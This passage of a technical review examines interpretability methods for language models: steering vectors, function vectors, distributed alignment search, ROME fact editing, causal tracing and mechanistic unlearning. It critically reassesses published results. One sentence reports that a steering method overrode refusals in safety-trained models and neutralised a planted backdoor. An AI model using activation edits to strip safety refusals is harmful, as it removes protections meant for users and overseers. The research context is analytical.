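The 1.34 is weaker evidence of self-repair than it seems, because these ablations again replaced outputs with averages. Nearly nine in ten of Phi's sign errors were minus signs, so an average over such cases could keep most of the push toward minus. A different edit, which subtracted the sign direction from two layers at $\alpha = 1$ and switched off some attention, lowered the lead by 6.70, which would be surprising if the rest of the network compensated for nearly every loss. Correction between adjacent layers is also an unlikely cause, since Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in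 the Phi models.

#### The paper's explanation

Agarwal and colleagues' results contradict their proposal that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Llama has the clearest amplifier, yet 35% of its minus signs flipped on determinants and 93% on integrals. Qwen, which they call the purest stamp, had lower rates on both tasks (24% and 40%).

Margin and redundancy fit the results better. On integrals in the second batch, Llama's wrong signs led by an average of 14.6 logits, and the edit lowered the lead of the minus signs by 20.7. In Phi, the average lead was 22.0 and the edit lowered it by 15.1, which was not enough to flip the sign in most cases. On determinants, Mistral's leads were so small that a third of the minus signs flipped even though the edit lowered the lead by only about 1 logit on average.

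Qwen fits less well. Its wrong determinants led by an average of 5.2 logits, and the edit lowered the lead by an average of 8.1 in the 25 cases tested, but only six flipped. The two averages come from different sets of cases, which may explain some of the mismatch. The researchers point instead to Qwen's rescue layers, which the edit doesn't change. But a layer that keeps pushing toward plus should make a minus easier to remove, as the −1 completed the flip in the first example above. It would hinder the edit only if its push toward plus shrank along with the stamp, like the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

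#### What counts as localization

The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence, because the paper measures localization only by how often the lead peaks in the last quarter of the network. Phi's 97% on determinants means that the lead nearly always peaked in the last ten of its 40 layers, but not that one or two layers were responsible. Direct logit attribution, another way of locating a behaviour, did reveal Phi's fifteen contributing layers.

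The margin is the difference between two output logits, and direct logit attribution shows which layers contribute to it. Neither requires an edit, although the researchers say that margin and redundancy are measurable only by intervening. A lead of 17.8 logits with fifteen contributing layers would have been good reason to doubt that editing two of those layers would work. Intervening is still necessary to find out how the other layers react.

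*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) offers more evidence that measurements of an unedited model can help predict steering. Across several model families and datasets, simple statistics of how well two groups of activations separate strongly predicted how well a difference-in-means vector worked. This evidence is correlational and covers only that kind of vector. In experiments with artificial data, the statistics mainly tracked whether the vector pointed along the true feature, so they may help detect a badly estimated direction. The edit in Phi failed for a different reason, because its direction came straight from the unembedding matrix but the margin was too large for the edit.

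## Whether an edit restores the model's own state or overrides it

Suppose a model has reached a running total of 12 and the next step is "add 2". An edit to its activations makes it answer 15 instead of 14. The edit may have changed the total to 13, in which case the model would answer 26 if the next step were "double it". Or it may have pushed the model toward the word "15", in which case it would tend to answer 15 after either step. To tell which of these happened, a researcher has to change the next step.

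A successful edit can therefore support claims of different strength. The weakest is that the edit changes the output. A stronger claim is that equally long vectors in other directions don't have the same effect. The strongest is that the edit writes a value that later layers use as if the model had computed it. An edit can meet the first two conditions and still override the model's computation, as the edit against minus signs in the previous section did when it removed correct minus signs along with mistaken ones.

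### Editing a hidden bit

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task that can test the strongest claim. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part, which doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does.

One version of the task follows the rules of the quaternions. The model works with arbitrary letters, but one can write the eight states as ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, so that the symbol is the visible part and the sign is the hidden bit. The moves are i, j, −i and −j, and each multiplies the current state from the left:

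$$ii = jj = -1, \quad ij = k, \quad ji = -k, \quad jk = i, \quad ik = -j$$

Starting from 1, the moves i then j give $ji = -k$, while j then i gives $ij = k$. The table shows the moves i, j, i, with an edit after the second.

| Move | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| i | i | i |
| j | ji = −k | −k, edited to k |
| i | i(−k) = j | ik = −j |

The researchers supplied the correct states up to the second move and left the printed sign alone. They changed only the residual stream at that sign's position, in layer 12 of 28. If $\mu(s)$ is the average stream there when the state is $s$, the edit is

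$$h' = h + \Pi\,\big(\mu(k) - \mu(-k)\big)$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part that lies within a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional stream. The paper says that the subspace comes from the average difference between the two signs for each visible part. That gives only four differences, which can't span 16 dimensions, but the discrepancy matters little because the edit reached full strength with one dimension in the quaternion version and two in the other.

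After the edit, the model's next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases. In the second version of the task, which uses the symmetries of a square and has different rules for the sign, it matched in 91%. Edits in a random subspace of the same size, or outside the chosen subspace, scored about 2%. The original model and a version trained only to give final answers stayed at chance, so the edit worked only in a model that had learned to compute from written states. Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, scored 93% and 94%.

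#### Two controls

An edit that only pushed the model toward minus would give the right answer in the table without changing the state. To test for this, Shih and colleagues ran a move-swap control, in which they kept the edited state and changed the next move. From k, the move i leads to −j but the move j leads to i, so a fixed push toward minus would fail on one of them. The share of answers that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the swapped move by 0.57 in the quaternion version and 0.68 in the other version. Since there are only two possible signs, the model was right about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively.

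The other control tests whether the model copies the next sign from the inserted activation. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation at one state might already contain the sign of the next. For instance, the researchers took an activation from a real example in state k, where the next move was j, which leads to i with a plus sign. They inserted it into a run where the next move was i, which leads to −j. Copying the source's next sign would have produced a plus instead of the minus that the current move requires. The model followed the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of the others.

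The remaining cases may be failed edits rather than copies. Flipping the sign of a state always flips the sign of the next one, so the conflicting sign is always also the one the model would have written without an edit.

The change also persisted when the model wrote its own states. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the next sign followed the edited state in 66% of quaternion cases and 90% of the others. The quaternion result fell just short of the 70% that the researchers had required beforehand. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of quaternion cases and 85% of the others.

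These experiments are good evidence that an edit can write a value the model then uses. But this is an easy case. The edited position holds the printed sign itself, so the edit makes the model misread one letter of text it wrote. Few behaviours that people want to steer depend on a value that the model has learned to write down at a known place.

A model can store a value compactly and still use it through several components. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other version, the strongest single connection accounted for 24%, and blocking four together removed 69%.

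### Function vectors

Function vectors are a natural candidate for an edit that writes a state in an ordinary model, because their construction starts from heads that carry information about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build them as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, followed by a new question. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
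2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and select the set $A$ of heads with the largest values.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task $t$:

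$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, $A$ contains ten heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no examples. Adding the average of the whole stream instead raised it only to 9.5%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised the share of completions with a correct opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

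The vector's effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. They conclude that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than pushing directly toward particular words. If so, adding the vector may give those layers information like "the task is opposites."

#### Function vectors and the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues first tested function vectors on the quaternion task. Vectors from example prompts transferred poorly, so the researchers averaged head outputs over the written states instead and chose five heads. They added eight times the resulting vector where they had edited the hidden bit, which gave the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out cases. A strong push toward one sign would score about 50%, since half of the moves from any state lead to each sign. The result is therefore weaker than it looks next to the register edit's 80%.

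The function vector's edit was 2.19 times as long as the edit that wrote the hidden bit, and the cosine between them was 0.254. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the squared length of the function vector's edit lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector did not write directly into that subspace, although later layers might have converted it into the same value.

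The energy share is weak evidence for this, because a small share of a long vector can still be a large push. The function vector moved the stream $2.19 \times 0.254 = 0.56$ times as far as the successful edit did along that edit's direction. If the sign depends on which average is closer, 0.56 is just past the halfway point. The small part of the function vector inside the subspace may therefore have produced the effect, with the rest making little difference. A better test would remove that part and steer with what remains.

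### Steering at the size of a natural change

Shih and colleagues then tested two word tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each shuffled prompt with one that had the same question and examples, but with each input matched to its correct output. The difference between the two activations at the last token shows how much the residual stream changes naturally when the examples make sense.

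If adding a function vector recreates the model's own state at that location, then copying in the activation from the correct prompt should also work there, and so should adding the function vector scaled down to the length of the natural change. The full-strength vectors were 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

The researchers measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one on 64 new prompts. They divided this gain by the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

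| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change for the same prompt, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
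| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The last four edits have the same norm as the full-strength function vector. The first row is only a unit of measurement. Its edit includes the final layer, where the activation directly determines the next token, so it was almost certain to work.

Full-strength steering produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, while both natural edits produced less than 2%. The function vectors therefore did not recreate what the model has at that layer. But the researchers added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8, at least five layers before the heads that supply them. The last token may not have received much information about the task by that point, in which case copying its activation would transfer nothing useful. Repeating the comparison just after those heads would be a fairer test of whether function vectors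 resemble the model's own task state.

Steering succeeded in both models, but there is evidence only for Llama that the effect depended on using the function vector for the task. In Llama, only that vector had a large positive effect. In Qwen, three comparison directions did at least as well on average, including the function vector for a different task.

Two further tests checked whether the vector had become a state. In the first, the researchers subtracted the vector again at a later layer. If the intervening layers had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived, but it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second, they assigned the answers to two arbitrary labels, then swapped them. A vector meaning "give the past tense" should favour whichever label stands for the past-tense form. The steering effect did not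 reverse with the swap, although the unsteered models usually followed the swap.

Shih and colleagues examined one task and one layer per model, choosing layers where steering worked well, and they edited only the last token. Their experiments don't rule out that the model holds the task state at other positions, spreads it over several activations or constructs it later.

### Many directions with the same effect

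Qwen's response to several different directions raises the question of whether behaviour can ever identify a single correct steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't. For a small vector $v$, the change in the logits is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every entry of the stream. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

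$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ gives another vector with the same effect. Someone who sees only the outputs could not tell which of these vectors is the model's direction for a concept such as honesty.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a vector that has no effect on any of the prompts. Such vectors form the null space of $J$, and nothing guarantees that any exist, because the vocabulary is much larger than the stream. To estimate how many there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, and found variation in about 60 directions. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so most of a 4,096-dimensional space would look unused in any model. An edit along a direction in which activations never vary can also have a strong effect. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the space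 of unused directions matches the null space.

Their behavioural tests measured five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores. The average differences in the two models were 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference. But a perpendicular vector doesn't have to lie in the null space. Adding one as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 54% to 84% as far as steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen2.5-3B. The outputs changed substantially in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure.

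Venkatesh and Kurapath still see equivalence in the logits, because adding a perpendicular vector changed them less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. That difference would be expected from geometry alone. For vectors of length one, adding a perpendicular vector moves the residual stream by 1, while replacing the steering vector with a perpendicular one moves it by $\sqrt{2}$. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio of the first logit change to the second would be 0.71. In Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

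For sentiment in Llama, the mean difference and the main direction in which the activations varied had a cosine of −0.54 but similar trait scores. The similar scores could mean that different directions have the same effect, or that both vectors barely change the sentiment.

The study therefore supports the conclusion that steering along different directions can give the same trait score but noticeably different outputs. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that steering vectors are interchangeable. A researcher who has only the trait score has no basis for saying that one of these directions is the model's own.

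### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, the method from the earlier tests on carrying in addition, starts from a hypothesised algorithm. In the task with Mary and John, one variable of the algorithm might be whether the repeated name comes first or second. The method takes two prompts that differ in this variable, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and swaps only part of the activation:

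$$h' = h_b + UU^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The edit replaces the base run's values along these directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts $U$ until the model's answer matches the one the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two answers, and the researcher chooses the number of directions.

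According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), if interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps with the predicted result) is perfect for every variable, all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and the algorithm.

Even a perfect alignment score can leave it unclear what a variable represents. The original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect alignments for two simple relations, equality and entailment between words. But the representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words, so the network may have stored the words and computed the relation later, instead of storing the relation as a single value.

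### When a swap activates an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified another problem, which a small network makes clear. The network turns an input $x$ into three activations and then an output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$. The first activation varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

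Suppose the swap is along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out the third activation. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swap changes the base activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly the source's answer. The first activation doesn't affect the output, but its difference between the two inputs sets the size of the change. The output changes only because the swap also changes the second activation. A researcher who saw only the answers would think that this direction carried the input.

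Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that encodes the position of the repeated name. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after it. A swap succeeds if it removes the right name's lead over the wrong one.

| Part swapped | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
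|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though swapping the whole MLP slightly favored the correct name. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix reduces 3,072 activations to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model, and many misleading directions are possible. In the residual stream, however, further experiments supported the direction that the search found.

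#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that it reflects how the network represents information, and that a test that removes the unread part of a direction can also reject good directions.

Their example is the third activation of the small network, which does carry the input. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The first part has no effect on the output because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Swapping with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction, so the test would reject the correct answer.

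The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling gives the full 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled, because the network has a single output and both remainders point along $(0, 2, 1)$. The objection therefore still applies in a different form, since the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

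Wu and colleagues also argue that the search found nothing in the MLP, since the edit flipped only 4.2% of answers. They warn that the lead is a misleading measure because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing any answer. But here the right name led by about 3.5 logits on average, so a 46.7% reduction is a substantial shift, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect would together change the answer. Still, an ordinary accuracy threshold would have rejected the direction because of its low flip rate.

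Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for facts in a larger GPT-2 model by training a separate direction for each pair of facts. They argue that training on one pair may produce a direction that only returns the source's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

Success on the training pairs isn't sufficient evidence in either paper. Comparing the edit with a swap of the whole component is a useful additional check because it doesn't require deciding which directions count as unread. If swapping one direction works but swapping the entire activation does not, the effect may depend on a combination of values that the model never produces by itself.

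### Training an edit to match the model's own behaviour

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (ICLR 2026) turns distributed alignment search into a steering method called Concept DAS. It keeps the swap but changes the training objective, so that the edit is trained to make the model's next-word probabilities match those it gives in the counterfactual case, where the concept is present.

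Many other methods train the edit to make wanted text as likely as possible. Suppose a model writing about the coast would choose "sea" with probability 0.6 and "ocean" with 0.4. An objective that rewards only "sea" keeps pushing its probability toward 1, while one that matches the model's probabilities stops at 0.6. The paper attributes the unnatural outputs of some steering methods to pushing probabilities too far in this way. Swapping also lets the method take the strength of the edit from real activations, and the same directions can add or remove a concept.

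The main alternative is to train on preferences. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with RePS, a method that trains one edit both to bring a concept into the text and to suppress it. The paper tests RePS on AxBench, a benchmark introduced in *AxBench* (2025), which had found that steering performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed existing steering methods trained to predict example text and narrowed the gap to prompting. It also kept suppressing concepts under adversarial prompts that defeated written instructions to suppress them.

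Concept DAS did not always beat preference-trained methods on AxBench, although it may gain more from larger models. In two safety case studies, it overrode refusals in safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor (a planted trigger for unwanted behaviour) in a model that reasons step by step, while maintaining the models' general abilities. The paper describes Concept DAS and preference-trained methods as complementary, and its results give no reason to expect that matching the model's own probabilities always steers better.

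Matching these probabilities also doesn't prove that the edit restores the model's own state. In the three-activation network, the swap along the wrong direction used values from a real run and reproduced the source's output perfectly, yet it set the second activation to 2, a value that no input produces. A closer test of Concept DAS would, like the move swap, keep the edited concept fixed, change what the model has to do with it, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

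## Changing weights: where facts are stored and where they can be edited

A steering vector works only while it is being added to the activations, but an edit to the weights stays in the model. The dispute over whether locating a mechanism makes it easier to edit began with weight edits that replace one fact with another, such as changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris.

### Causal tracing

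Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which activations a model needs in order to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
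3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation, at one layer and one token, to its value from step 1.

The indirect effect of that activation is then the probability of "Seattle" in step 3 minus its probability in step 2.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

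A further test supports the role of the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but froze the MLPs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers still worked, so the information in the low layers must pass through the middle MLPs to affect the answer.

Meng et al. (2022) concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when processing its last token, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

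### ROME's edit to one matrix

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in a single MLP. The matrix $W$ turns the MLP's neuron activations $k$ into its output $v = Wk$, which ROME treats as looking up a value $v$ for a key $k$. ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. **The key.** Record the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after various random opening words, and average them to get $k_*$.
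2. **The value.** Use gradient descent to find an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. **The update.** Change $W$ so that the key returns the new value.

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly ordinary inputs activate the neurons and which neurons are active together. Its role becomes clear if we apply the update to some other input $k$. The output then shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction

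$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

For $k = k_*$ the fraction is 1, so the Space Needle gets its new value in full. Suppose there are two neurons, $k_* = (1, 1)$, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first neuron more. An input that activates only the first neuron gets 0.2 of the shift, and one that activates only the second gets 0.8. Without $C$, both would get 0.5. The correction therefore puts most of the change on the neuron that ordinary text uses less, which disturbs fewer other inputs.

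ROME's update is one column times one row, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer. ROME also doesn't depend on attention; *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, which has no attention layers.

For their main test, Meng and colleagues collected CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to which the model initially assigns a low probability. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other places in Seattle, the old answer should remain more likely.

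| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at different layers and tokens. ROME worked best at the subject's last token, and its effect on paraphrases was largest at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing effect. The paper took this agreement as confirmation that it had found where the model stores facts. But both peaks are averages over many facts, so a fact whose own tracing effect peaks elsewhere might still be easiest to edit near layer 18.

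ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. A statement that begins with the Space Needle and one that begins with Seattle's landmark need separate edits, as we would expect if the key represents the subject.

### Tracing and edit success for 652 facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and a related method, MEMIT, spreads its update over several nearby layers. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20 instead.

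They measured the tracing effect at each layer as the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. In their Space Needle example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They restored MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at a time and used the highest score across tokens. They measured edit success with the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores $0.97/0.98$, or 0.99.

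If tracing finds the right layer for each fact, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. But the correlation between how strongly tracing links a fact to layer 6 and how well edits there work was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the edits at all the layers they tested and used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The layer number alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score ($R^2 = 0.947$), the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

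#### Four altered editing problems

Perhaps tracing is a poor guide to inserting a false fact but a good one to some other edit. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other problems, each closer to causal tracing in some respect:

- **Tracing Reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of the true answer.
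- **Fact Forcing** makes the model give the true answer even though the subject is noisy.

They repeated all five problems with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows the $R^2$ from the layer alone and how much the tracing effect added to it.

| Problem | ROME, layer alone | Added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
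| Inserting a false fact | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 | 0.015 | 0.751 | 0.001 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.634 | 0.032 |

The one partial success was Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about an additional 3% of the variance, or nearly 9% of what the layer had left unexplained. The link is therefore weak but real, and it didn't extend to ROME. Fact Forcing also has no practical use, since there is no need for a model that answers questions about scrambled names.

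#### How much there was to predict

The regression's figure of 0.947 overstates how much the choice of layer mattered. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. If eight layers all score 0.98 and a ninth scores 0.2, the layer number predicts the score almost perfectly, even though choosing among the first eight makes no difference. The regression mostly shows that the last layer is a poor place to edit. The high scores elsewhere also left little for tracing to predict, because an edit that nearly always works can't work much better in the layer that tracing identifies.

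This ceiling doesn't explain the whole result. When Hase and colleagues measured ROME's success on paraphrases instead, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, yet tracing added just 2.4 points. In Fact Amplification with fine-tuning of five layers, more than half the variation was unexplained, and tracing added 1.1 points.

The regressions have a weakness as a test of layer choice because they pool easy and hard facts. If one fact is hard to edit in every layer and another is easy in every layer, that difference counts as variation that tracing failed to explain. Comparing layers within each fact would show more directly whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit.

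The negative result held up under many other checks. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, a wider tracing window, tracing at the subject's last token only, and a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero. They also separately analyzed 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If spread-out storage had hidden the link, the link should have appeared in these facts, but tracing raised $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929.

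#### Why editing works in so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model.

The way ROME chooses its value helps explain overriding. ROME uses gradient descent to find an output at the chosen layer that makes the model predict "Paris", repeating the search for each layer. A high rewrite score therefore shows that such an output exists at that layer, which is possible even if the layer contributed nothing to "Seattle". If any middle MLP could store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjecture, we would also expect little connection between tracing and editing within the middle layers, but this conjecture doesn't explain why edits to layer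 1 work.

Tracing finds activations that carry the information, which can be well downstream of the weights that supplied it. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 retrieves "Seattle" and the MLP in layer 12 amplifies it. Restoring layer 12's output brings back the answer, even though layer 12's weights may store nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues therefore argue that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions. On that view, a successful edit isn't evidence that a localization was right, and their result doesn't show that it was wrong.

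They still credit causal tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average. Researchers have also continued to use averaged tracing results to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced 100 prompts in a two-layer toy model, found that the first MLP had a larger effect, and edited it.

### Looking a fact up and extracting it

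In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept the negative result for causal tracing but argue that a different kind of localization helps. They distinguish two stages of recall. In fact lookup, MLPs in fairly early layers add information to an athlete's name, such as that the person plays basketball. In extraction, later heads and MLPs move the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. Methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, may favour the extraction stage.

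Where an edit is made matters because a model can extract the same fact in several ways. If an edit only stops the model from completing "plays the sport of" with "basketball", the model may still extract the fact another way when it answers a multiple-choice question. An edit to the lookup stage would change the fact however the model extracts it.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained a linear probe at each layer on a dataset of athletes and their sports, then chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. Choosing layers this way is better than choosing the one with the highest accuracy, because a rise suggests that the layer is adding the information and not just passing it on. Some attention heads also affected the representation, but the researchers left them out.

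CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects unchanged. They first identified the extraction components by patching the direct paths from each component to the output. Then they patched the paths from each MLP to those components and selected the MLPs with the largest effects.

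Each edit fine-tuned only the selected components. The lookup, tracing and random selections had roughly the same number of trainable parameters. Training also included other facts and ordinary text to limit damage.

#### Other answer formats

All the selections did nearly equally well on prompts in the format used for editing, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. When the task was to change the sport of 16 or 64 athletes, the lookup edits produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than any other selection. When it was to change every athlete in one sport to a golfer, most selections did about equally well, and lookup had only a small advantage.

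The next table comes from a related task, in which the model had to forget that basketball players play basketball. It shows how often the model still gave the right sport, along with its score on the MMLU exam.

| Parts trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Selected by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
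| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Lookup edits clearly beat edits guided by the two tracing methods, but they beat training the whole model by much less. A score of 11% is also hard to interpret as forgetting. The questions offered four sports, so a model that had lost the information and guessed would choose basketball about a quarter of the time. This model has probably learned to avoid the answer.

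On CounterFact, lookup edits were also best on multiple-choice questions. They did best on paraphrases when the model learned all the facts together, but edits to random components did better when it learned them in four batches. Paraphrase results did not differ significantly in a separate experiment that matched the number of weights changed.

#### Relearning

Guo and colleagues tested whether the original facts were still in the weights by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The two halves share no facts, so a model that recovers the second half must have kept some information about it. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

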